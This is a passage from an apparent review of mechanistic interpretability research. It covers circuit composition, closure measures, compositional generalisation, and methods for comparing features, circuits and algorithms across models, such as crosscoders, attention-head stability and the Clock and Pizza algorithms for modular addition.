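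To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every neuron in either one and held the rest at their average values from the first circuit's task. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo, but their union got 78% of echo cases right. Joining swap and reverse raised the accuracy on shift to 33%. Combining circuits also lowered accuracy on tasks that one of them could already do. The reverse circuit alone got 96% of reversals right and the swap circuit alone got 27%, while their union got 45%.

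The 78% is striking, but it isn't clear that the two circuits composed. Repeating A B C D and then reversing it gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D, so the union is not performing one operation after the other. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added neurons shift the activations towards a region from which the model can do echo. The full model had also learned echo during training, so restoring enough of its neurons, from any circuit, would eventually bring the skill back. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit would show how much of the improvement depends on the reverse circuit. Adding primitive vectors is a more direct test of composition, because the experimenter can predict which task the sum should perform.

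### Explanations that add up

If a researcher correctly describes every part of a network, the descriptions should together explain what the whole network does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formal framework using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. The framework's main requirements can be stated without the mathematics.

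First, explanations must agree with behaviour. If someone labels a component a "colour detector" because of its place in the network's wiring diagram, someone else who sees only what the component computes should arrive at the same label. If the component responds to shape instead, the explanation fails. This condition resembles the one in causal abstraction, where two routes must also lead to the same result.

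Second, the explanation of a part must be detailed enough to rebuild what the part does. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any component, but nobody could reconstruct the component from it. If $f$ is the part's actual behaviour and $\hat f$ the behaviour rebuilt from its explanation, the framework requires

$$d(f, \hat f) \le \epsilon$$

for every part, where the user chooses the distance $d$ and the tolerance $\epsilon$.

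Among the explanations that pass, the framework prefers the shortest. Since nobody can measure the length of an explanation in a person's head, Gauderis and colleagues use a substitute:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part}) + L(\text{interpretation}).$$

The last term is the cost of translating the parts' behaviour into human concepts.

The shortest description of the explanation is provably never longer than $L$. Interpreting the network's behaviour gives the explanation, so it is enough to describe the behaviour and the method of interpretation. A list of the parts and their connections describes the behaviour. By the definition of $L$, rewriting a network in simpler parts lowers $L$ only if it saves more bits on the parts and connections than it adds to the description of the method of interpretation.

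The worked example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Decomposition | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one undivided box | 3 × 16 | 256 × 8 | 2,096 bits |
| animal and colour paths share a component | 10 × 16 | 208 × 8 | 1,824 bits |
| separate paths | 9 × 16 | 200 × 8 | 1,744 bits |

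The version with separate paths has the shortest description and is also the easiest to explain. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit counts matter less than which description is shorter. Between the two divided versions, the separate paths are shorter whatever the exact counts, because they need fewer wires and fewer weights. But the undivided box would have the shortest description of the three if a box or wire took more than about 75 bits to describe.

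The theorem gives an upper limit, so lowering $L$ doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. The tolerance limits the error of each part but not of the whole. If one part is off by 0.01 and feeds another that multiplies by 100, the output is off by 1. The effort people need to interpret the explanation also remains unmeasured. The framework relies on choosing a code in which shorter descriptions are easier to understand, and experiments with people would have to show whether a given code has this property. Gauderis and colleagues leave describing the parts and validating the descriptions for separate treatment, and they don't apply the framework to a trained network. For now, the framework is more useful for finding what a claim about composition leaves out than for scoring the claim.

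### From parts to generalisation

Interest in all these measurements rests largely on an unreliable inference, that a network representing parts separately can handle new combinations of them. By this reasoning, a network that represents red and square separately should be able to handle a red square even if it has only seen red circles and blue squares. People also make the reverse inference, from success on new combinations to separate representations, which is unreliable too.

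A network can generalise even if the usual measures would not find parts in it. Replacing each $(x, y)$ in the first table of activations with $(x,\; y + xy)$ gives (1, 2) for the blue square, (4, 5) for the red square, (1, 6) for the blue circle and (4, 15) for the red circle, which raises the parallelogram gap from 0 to 6. If the next layer divides the second number by $1 + x$, it recovers the original values, and the network behaves exactly as before on every combination, old or new. In a less artificial case, the speaker–listener experiment, two languages had quite different errors (4.30 and 2.96), but their listeners received almost the same reward on unseen objects (0.61 and 0.59).

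This is consistent with the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, which covers representations that meet particular requirements under standard training. Training may make scrambled codes like the one above unlikely in vision models. But the theorem can't justify the inference for a network that reads its representations in some other way.

Separate parts don't guarantee generalisation. Lepori and colleagues imagine a system that represents colour and shape separately but assigns blue a very low probability, and so labels a blue circle as red. Their experiments, like those of Mondorf and colleagues, test networks on kinds of input that occurred in training. These tests can show that a network has separable parts, but Lepori and colleagues leave open how this relates to generalisation. An earlier study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that separate parts lead to generalisation.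 Its networks had separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication, but on other datasets the subnetworks that solved one portion of the problems often failed on another.

Connecting the two requires measuring both in the same network. A researcher could train a network without any red circles, test it on them, and include them when computing the parallelogram gap. If the network succeeds, an intervention can test whether the structure explains the success. In the first example, adding the colour change measured on squares, (3, 0), to the activation for a blue circle gives (4, 3). If the network then classifies the result as a red circle, its later layers use colour in the same way for both shapes. If it classifies real red circles correctly but not this constructed activation, it generalises in some other way. Even success on both tests would cover only pairs of properties, so it wouldn't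 show whether the network can handle deeper combinations.

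## Measuring closure

A network that can combine two properties or two steps may still fail on deeper combinations. Researchers use "closure" for the full range of what the network could reach, but also for two other things, and each of the three needs its own measurement.

| Use of the word | Meaning | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generative closure | everything that repeated combination of given primitives can produce | success on combinations that training left out, especially deeper ones |
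| Self-containment | a high-level description predicts or controls its own future without lower-level detail | how much the detail would improve the prediction |
| Closure of a traced circuit | following strong inputs backwards from an output turns up no new components | the size of the final set, and the effect of removing it or keeping only it |

### What a set of primitives can reach

Momennejad and Raileanu write $P$ for a set of primitives, $C$ for the operators that combine them, and $\mathcal{L}(P, C)$ for the closure.

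Suppose the only primitive is "add 2" on a clock with the numbers 0 to 5, and the only operator is "do one step after another". Two steps add 4, and three add 6, which changes nothing. More steps only repeat these results, so the closure contains the shifts by 0, 2 and 4. If we include "add 3" as a primitive, we also get $2 + 3 = 5$ and $4 + 3 = 7$, which is 1 on this clock. The closure now contains all six shifts.

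A closure can easily be infinite. For example, the number 0 and the rule "add 1" generate all the natural numbers. Momennejad and Raileanu state that any finite set of primitives has an unbounded closure if one operator is recursive and outputs can serve as inputs. However, they are counting compositions rather than distinct results. "Add 2", "add 2 twice" and so on are infinitely many compositions, but on the clock they produce only three different shifts. A measurement of closure therefore has to specify when two compositions count as the same.

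The hard part is finding a minimal generating set, the smallest $P$ and $C$ whose closure covers the tasks of interest. Momennejad and Raileanu suggest choosing the set that gives the shortest description of all successful solutions. On the clock, let the tasks be the five shifts that change something, and let storing a primitive cost as much as three steps:

| Primitives | Steps needed for all five shifts | Total cost |
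|---|---|---|
| add 1 | 15 | 18 |
| add 2, add 3 | 9 | 15 |
| add 1, add 3 | 9 | 15 |
| all five shifts | 5 | 20 |

Two pairs tie for the fewest steps, and both take fewer than the smallest set, so researchers who report different pairs could both be right. If storing a primitive took only one step, memorising all five shifts would take fewer steps (10) than using either pair (11). The problem is much harder in a trained network because the candidate primitives are uncertain.

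Momennejad and Raileanu propose several metrics, including these:

- Primitive reuse: how often a primitive appears across different families of tasks.
- Depth generalisation: success on combinations deeper than those in training.
- Transfer by recombination: success when the environment or the required combination changes but the primitives stay the same.

They don't give formulas for these metrics or measure them in any network. Reuse by itself would be a weak test, because punctuation clusters like those of Lippl and colleagues would appear in every family of tasks. Depth generalisation is easier to test, and several studies have measured something close to it.

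### Closure over a language

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) defines the compositional closure of a set of training stories $A$ as every story that can be built from the words and grammatical rules in $A$. It also defines two narrower closures to separate the ways a model can fail. The systematic closure contains stories made by swapping parts of the same grammatical type, and the productive closure contains longer stories made by applying the rules freely, up to a chosen limit.

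For yes-or-no questions, Duneau compares the accuracy on $A$ with the accuracy on a set $B$ of new stories from the closure:

$$\text{drop} = \max(0,\ \text{acc}_A - \text{acc}_B), \qquad \text{score} = (1 - 2 \times \text{drop}) \times \text{acc}_A.$$

A model with accuracies of 95% and 80% has a drop of 0.15 and a score of 0.665. The score can rank a worse model above a better one. A model with accuracies of 95% and 60% scores 0.285, while one that guesses on both sets scores 0.5, despite being less accurate on both. Reporting the two accuracies alongside the score is safer.

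Each test was a simple story, such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", followed by a question about whether a person is in a place. Duneau's models represent words as small neural networks or as simulated quantum circuits, and the grammar determines how to connect them. Building in composition this way did not guarantee generalisation, as the non-linear neural model's accuracy fell to chance on the systematic closure.

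Duneau also examined the parts of a quantum model that became less accurate as stories got longer. The model did not reliably track the order in which someone visited places, and the presence of other people in a place affected its answer. The grammar connected the parts correctly, but training had given some of them the wrong meaning.

### Deeper than the training examples

Language models have no such grammar built in, and in recent tests they generalised only a little beyond the depths they were trained on. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), training on problems of depth 2 and 4 improved accuracy by 20 percentage points at depth 6 but by only 7 at depth 8. Adding depth-6 problems to the training raised accuracy at depth 6 by another 7 points and left it unchanged at depth 8. Training on depth-8 problems closed most of the gap at that depth, so the architecture had not been holding the model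 back.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for short programs. Depth-3 examples slightly improved performance at depth 4, but the benefit stopped growing after 250 examples, and reinforcement learning did not raise the limit set by those examples. This result is weaker evidence about closure because the model had not mastered the shallow programs either. Even with the most depth-3 examples, it solved only 28.2% of depth-2 tasks when given 64 attempts at each.

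Accuracy can also fall with depth because errors accumulate over steps. A network that independently gets each step right 95% of the time will get $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of eight-step problems right, even if it combines steps perfectly. A depth test therefore needs the accuracy predicted from single-step errors as a baseline.

How well a model handles greater depth also depends on how it lays out its work. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that evaluate nested expressions in one long chain of thought with models that open a separate context for each subproblem and return the result. Both were nearly perfect up to the maximum depth in training. Beyond it, accuracy fell steadily with a single chain of thought, while the recursive model stayed accurate at more than twice that depth. The recursive model had trouble only with the longest calculations, where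 some individual subproblems were longer than any in training. A failure at greater depth therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the primitives.

Short training examples may also omit combinations that longer examples require. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) found this for networks that combine a sequence in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Suppose such a network trains on two-step sequences of "add 2" and "add 3". It will learn that $2 + 2 = 4$ and $2 + 3 = 5$. The four-step sequence 2, 2, 2, 3 then requires it to combine 4 with 5, which it never did in training. Before attributing an error to depth, a researcher should check whether the training data included every pair the test requires.

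*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) studies the closure of a set of facts under a rule. In one of its artificial worlds, actions F and R lead to the same state in either order. If F leads from state 1 to 0, and R leads from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, then F must lead from 3 to 2. The proof depth of a fact is the number of rounds of such inferences needed to derive it from the training facts. Accuracy was 95% on facts of depth one and 49% on facts of depth two.

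The training method strongly affected how much of the closure a network reached. Detkov and Thomson trained networks on paths of two actions. Networks that saw the state in the middle of each path got under 1% of the unseen facts right, across three kinds of rule, while networks that didn't see it got 96% right. The paths were identical, so the same facts followed from them in both cases. Networks trained either way did not learn that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start, as repeating "add 2" three times does on the clock.

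### Descriptions that predict themselves

A description can leave out almost everything about a system and still be self-contained. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples, which let us make predictions without tracking individual molecules. If a network's features were self-contained, a researcher could predict how they change without looking at the neurons.

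*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of closure. Let $X_t$ be the full state of a system at time $t$, and let $Z_t = f(X_t)$ be the high-level description.

- Informational closure: the past of $X$ predicts the future of $Z$ no better than the past of $Z$ does. In terms of mutual information, $I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$.
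- Causal closure: every difference in $X$ that affects the future of $Z$ is visible in $Z$, so one can control $Z$ without knowing the details.
- Computational closure: merging states in the simplest machine that predicts $X$ gives the simplest machine that predicts $Z$.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent, and for descriptions of the form $Z_t = f(X_t)$ both imply computational closure. Computational closure doesn't imply either of them. Unless $X$ includes everything that matters, the definition of causal closure supports only claims about prediction, not causation.

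A system with three states, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$, shows how these differ. The high-level description merges $a_1$ and $a_2$ into $A$. Whenever a step ends in $A$, a coin toss decides between $a_1$ and $a_2$. From $b$, the system returns to $A$ with probability 0.2.

Suppose first that $a_1$ and $a_2$ both lead to $b$ with probability 0.3. Knowing which of them the system is in doesn't improve the prediction, so the merged description has informational and causal closure. Now suppose that $a_1$ leads to $b$ with probability 0.1 and $a_2$ with probability 0.5. If $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$, knowing the exact state in $A$ reduces the uncertainty about the next step by

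$$H(0.3) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.1) + H(0.5)\right] \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}.$$

The merged description is no longer self-contained. Keeping the system out of $b$ requires putting it in $a_1$, and "put it in $A$" isn't precise enough.

However, an observer who sees only $A$ and $b$ can't tell the two systems apart. Both leave $A$ with probability 0.3, whatever happened before, because the coin toss makes $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally likely. High-level data alone therefore can't establish self-containment. The second system also has computational closure, since merging $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the three-state machine gives the right two-state machine for the merged process. This result depends on the coin toss. If someone starts the system in $a_1$, it moves to $b$ on the first step with probability 0.1, not the 0.3 given by the two-state machine.

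Self-containment can also be trivial. A description that assigns the same value to every state predicts itself perfectly, and one that keeps only a source of pure noise is self-contained because no further detail would improve its predictions. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases by checking whether the predictive machine has only one state. A test on a network would need to include the same check, or an uninformative feature could get a perfect score.

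### How little is known about trained networks

Rosas and colleagues apply their theory to gases, magnets, random walks and a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose weights come from a formula rather than from training. Direct tests of these conditions in trained networks are hard to find.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, come close. Their network has 500 units with fixed random connections and a trained layer that compresses the units' activity to 10 numbers. They measured how well the main components of this compressed representation, $V$, predict their own next values, and subtracted what each unit $X^i$ predicts separately:

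$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X^i_t; V_{t+1}).$$

They also added a correction for information that pairs of units share. $\Psi$ fell during about the first 10 rounds of training and then rose. In control networks with scrambled training targets, $\Psi$ fell but didn't rise again, so the rise seems to reflect learning the task.

This doesn't show that the representation became self-contained. $\Psi$ was negative throughout because the sum repeatedly counts information that many units share, and only changes in $\Psi$ are meaningful. A test of closure would measure how much the 500 units together add to the prediction from $V$.

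One could run a similar test on a transformer, with layers in place of time steps, by taking two inputs with the same feature strengths at one layer, swapping the part of the activations that the features don't capture, and checking whether the features at the next layer change. Causal abstraction also compares levels, but it requires a specific algorithm, whereas this test checks whether any rule determines the next layer's features from the current ones. Marks and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply without the residual stream's error nodes. This gives some reason to doubt that the features would pass, since removing the errors should matter little if the features contain everything relevant to the task.

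### Circuits that stop growing

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses "closure" for a set of components behind a single prediction. The components are individual MLP neurons and individual channels of attention heads, 46,080 in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The procedure works backwards:

1. Rank the components by how much they add to the logit of the predicted token, and keep the top ones until they account for 90% of the net total.
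2. For each neuron in the set, add its strongest sources until they account for 90% of its input. Leaving out rescaling, source $v$ contributes $a_v\,(c_v \cdot r_x)$ to neuron $x$, where $a_v$ is the source's activation, $c_v$ the direction it writes and $r_x$ the direction the neuron reads.
3. Repeat step 2 for the new neurons until no new components appear.

The set typically grew from 53 components to 336 after one step back and to 736 in the end, or 1.6% of the model. It had to stop growing because a component can take input only from earlier ones and the model has 12 layers. Its small final size is the interesting result, and it arose because many neurons share the same sources.

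The size depends on the counting rules. Many contributions cancel, so if step 1 had to cover 90% of the total absolute contribution, it would start with 23,971 components instead of 53. Lowering the share in step 2 from 90% to 50% shrinks the final set by about two thirds. The trace stops at attention channels because following them would lead to earlier positions in the text, so it doesn't show how the information at those positions arose.

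The links between components are real. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources reduced its activation to about a third, while removing eight random ones hardly changed it. Removing the whole closure changed every prediction tested. But when Oskin kept only the closure, the prediction survived in 60% of 150 cases, compared with 65% for the same number of components chosen for having the largest direct contributions to the logit. In a first test with 28 predictions, the closure had done better, 54% against 32%, so small samples can mislead here.

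A traced circuit can therefore be closed without being self-contained. The search finds no more strong inputs to add, but components outside the circuit still affect the result. The circuit also includes many components that the prediction doesn't need. A separate search found sets with a median of eight components that reproduced the predicted token when every other component at that position output zero. These sets weren't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, about a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the original ones.

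## Comparing features, circuits and algorithms across models and training runs

Two sets of components in one network can produce the same prediction without sharing any components. Comparing two networks is harder still, because nothing marks which component in one corresponds to which in the other. Swapping two neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small, along with all their weights, changes the position of each neuron but not what the network computes. Two training runs with different seeds can therefore learn the same thing and store it in different neurons. Directions in the residual stream are no easier to compare, because rotating the stream can also leave the network's behavior unchanged.

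Every comparison needs a matching rule, a procedure for deciding which parts of one network correspond to which parts of the other. Different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks.

### Three ways to match activations

One rule is to run both networks on the same texts and pair the neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Another compares whole layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether two layers arrange the inputs in the same way. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

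$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

A third option is to fit a linear map that predicts one layer's activations from the other's and measure how much of the variance it explains.

Suppose that one network has two neurons whose activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Two other networks carry the same information in different forms:

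| Activations in the other network | Best correlation with $x_1$ | CKA | Variance a linear map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt 2$ | 0.71 | 1 | 100% |
| $x_1$ and $3x_2$ | 1 | 0.78 | 100% |

Neuron matching gives a higher score to the network with $3x_2$, CKA gives a higher score to the one that mixes the two values, and a linear map fits both perfectly. The right measure depends on the claim. Reusing a neuron's label requires the neurons to match, but a linear map is enough to check whether the same information is available. Scores for whole layers also hide rare features, because these contribute little to the total variation.

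Even two SAEs trained on the same network can have fewer than half of their features in common, so training a separate SAE on each network and matching the features isn't a reliable way to compare the networks' features.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both networks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which has had further training (fine-tuning) to hold conversations. The encoder reads both models' activations at a token and computes a single strength $f_j$ for each dictionary element. Each element has two decoder vectors, one per model:

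$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If an element matters only to the chat model, its base vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort elements by

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

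which is about 0.5 for a shared element and 1 for one that belongs to the chat model alone. The original design, with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, gave 3,176 elements that seemed exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues showed that most of them were not, and that the penalty was to blame.

The penalty can erase a weak base vector altogether. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, along the same direction. If we set $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, training chooses the lengths $b$ and $c$ of the two decoder vectors to minimise

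$$(0.4 - b)^2 + (1 - c)^2 + 0.8\,(b + c).$$

The minimum is at $b = 0$ and $c = 0.6$, so $\Delta = 1$ even though the base model has the feature at 40% of the strength.

The penalty also allows duplicate elements. One shared element with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds $f(1+1) = 2f$ to the penalty. Two separate elements, one for the chat model and one for the base model, each with one vector of length 1, add the same total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared element. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

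Their correction, Latent Scaling, measures how well an element's chat vector explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the element is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In the example, $\nu = 0.67/1.67 = 0.4$, which recovers the true relative strength. A duplicated feature appears in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation, and an erased one appears in the reconstruction error, the part the crosscoder misses. Computing the ratio separately for each part therefore shows which fault occurred.

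A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both faults. It doesn't penalise the length of the decoder vectors, and a duplicate pair would use up two of the limited number of active elements. To check that the remaining differences matter, the researchers added selected elements to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. They split the 3,176 elements with the highest $\Delta$ into an upper and a lower half. At the start of a reply, adding the upper half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. Ranking by $\Delta$ did not pick out the useful elements in the original design.

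The surviving elements include one for questions about the model's own experiences and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% of the surviving elements activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. But over whole replies, the full dictionary reduced the divergence by only 59%, and the crosscoder's errors held at least as much information about the difference between the models. A crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different texts.

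Small changes are harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, using steering and ablation to check the three elements that differed most in each. BatchTopK crosscoders found elements that affected the new behaviour in four models, and a crosscoder designed for small differences found them in all ten. In a control case with no real difference, its $\Delta$ values stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, which is good evidence that it doesn't report false differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different architectures, but treats its results as leads that other methods need to validate.

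Crosscoders can also follow a single model through pretraining by giving each feature one decoder vector per checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through). The lengths of these vectors should show when the feature appears, but the original penalty would distort this history too. With the settings above, a feature whose strength grows from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four checkpoints would get vectors of length 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and would seem to emerge only at the third.

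### Attention heads from different seeds

Attention heads are easier to match than neurons because a head's attention pattern refers to positions in the text, which are the same for every network. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies each of various small models with two, four or eight layers, and five copies each of models the size of GPT-2 small, changing only the seed within each group. For every head $h$ in one copy, they looked for the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention patterns, and averaged the result over all the other copies:

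$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{h'}\; \bar s_n(h, h').$$

Here $\bar s_n(h, h')$ is the average cosine similarity between the two heads' patterns over 100 prompts, and $N$ is the number of copies. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Agreement between seeds also depends on the training recipe. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits the growth of the weights, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable and left prediction quality almost unchanged.

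These scores need a baseline, because unrelated heads can also have similar patterns. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always to the first token, their patterns on a three-token prompt differ only at the third token, since the first token can attend only to itself. Their cosine similarity is 0.67, but on a 50-token prompt it is 0.04. Bali and colleagues report that stability falls sharply with longer prompts, and some of that fall may come from the score itself. Heads in early and late layers also resemble their neighbours more, which makes a good match easier to find.

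*Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the overlap between circuits can be misleading without a random baseline. The study repeatedly searched for circuits in models that answer questions about images, changing the seed of the search but not of training, and compared their overlap with that of random circuits of the same size and layout. For neurons in Gemma 3 4B, circuits from two searches on a test about diagrams had an average Jaccard index of 0.72, but random circuits reached 0.70. For neurons in Qwen3-VL 2B on a different test, the index was 0.38 and the random value was 0.22. The Qwen result is better evidence of a reproducible circuit, despite its lower index, because it exceeds its baseline by more.

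Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads. However, they measured the residual stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, so the two numbers come from different matching rules as well as different parts of the model.

### The same algorithm with different heads

If individual heads are unstable, the algorithm might still be the same. Two earlier studies made this idea popular.

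Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 medium and found the same classes of heads as in GPT-2 small. The negative name movers differed, however. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, but in GPT-2 medium a single head attends only to the repeated name and lowers its logit, and it had a larger effect than any other head. The researchers then studied a second task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. When they kept the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit were in both. Adjusting four heads to behave as they did in the John and Mary task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap alone.

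In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Attention heads often changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over this function and performance held steady.

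To test whether the algorithm had changed, they selected the heads for each role afresh at every checkpoint and measured each step by

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could feed this step}}.$$

If these effects were 1.5 and 2.5, the expected heads would account for 60% of the step. The scores were mostly above 50% (above 70% for the last step) and changed little once the circuit had formed.

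This supports the claim that the outline of the algorithm persists, though with a score of 60%, another mechanism could still appear and disappear in the remaining 40%. The details also varied with scale, as Pythia-160M worked without the duplicate token heads that larger models used. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models using two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (a variant that replaces the gradient with a different signal). The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If one group studies GPT-2 with one method and another studies Llama with the other, their circuits may therefore differ because of the method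 rather than the model.

The high overlap between tasks also weakens claims of reuse. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were whole MLP layers, which Merullo and colleagues left out of their comparison, so their result doesn't have this weakness.

Li and Subramani also tracked the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 through pretraining. The share of components that recurred across examples of a task was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The Pythia results compare checkpoints instead of examples, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. OLMo-2 performed near chance on the tasks for most of training, so its early consistency may be weak evidence of how it solves them.

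Whether a circuit is universal depends on which of its properties one compares. *What, Where, and How* (2026) studied two models trained on code. The same concepts had their own circuits in both models, but the layers that processed them and the way the circuits built up differed. Two models are too few to show whether the data, the architecture or the starting weights caused the differences.

### The Clock and the Pizza

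Modular addition allows a closer comparison because researchers can write down the candidate algorithms. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer performs this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called that method the Clock and reported that similar networks use another, the Pizza. Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle, as on a clock face.

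To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the Clock method adds their angles, 270° and 150°. The total is 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza method averages the two points. Their midpoint lies at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling that angle gives 420° again, so the answer is the same.

The difference shows in the logits. For numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ and $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle, the logit for the answer $c$ is

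$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The trained networks, which added modulo 59, compensated by using several circles with different spacings. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

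Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor in the Pizza formula to classify networks. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the spread of the correct logits among sums with the same $a - b$, divided by the spread among all sums. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. They then varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, from none (constant attention) to all. Networks changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which was at a higher level of attention for wider networks. Every network in this comparison was 100% accurate. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the classification covers only those.

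In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network from the original study, examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, and grouped neurons that used the same spacing. In both networks, the two directions of greatest variation explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled the same disc, whereas the Clock description predicts points on the rim. The neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which is supposedly a sign of the Pizza algorithm.

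They explain the disc with a model of a neuron's input,

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi').$$

If the two phases are equal for every neuron, the points provably form a disc. If the phases vary independently, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A network that received its two numbers side by side rather than added together produced the torus.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the networks share an algorithm at a higher level of abstraction, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks favours a set of evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer.

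This doesn't refute the original measurements, since the logits of the two networks do depend on $a - b$ to very different degrees. The networks have similar neuron inputs and use a similar general strategy, but their outputs differ. The Pizza algorithm was also an incomplete account of the mechanism because, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Zhong and colleagues treated the MLP that doubles the angle as a black box. Researchers who claim that two networks use the same algorithm therefore have to specify the level of description and where in the network they looked.

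### Comparing algorithms without naming them

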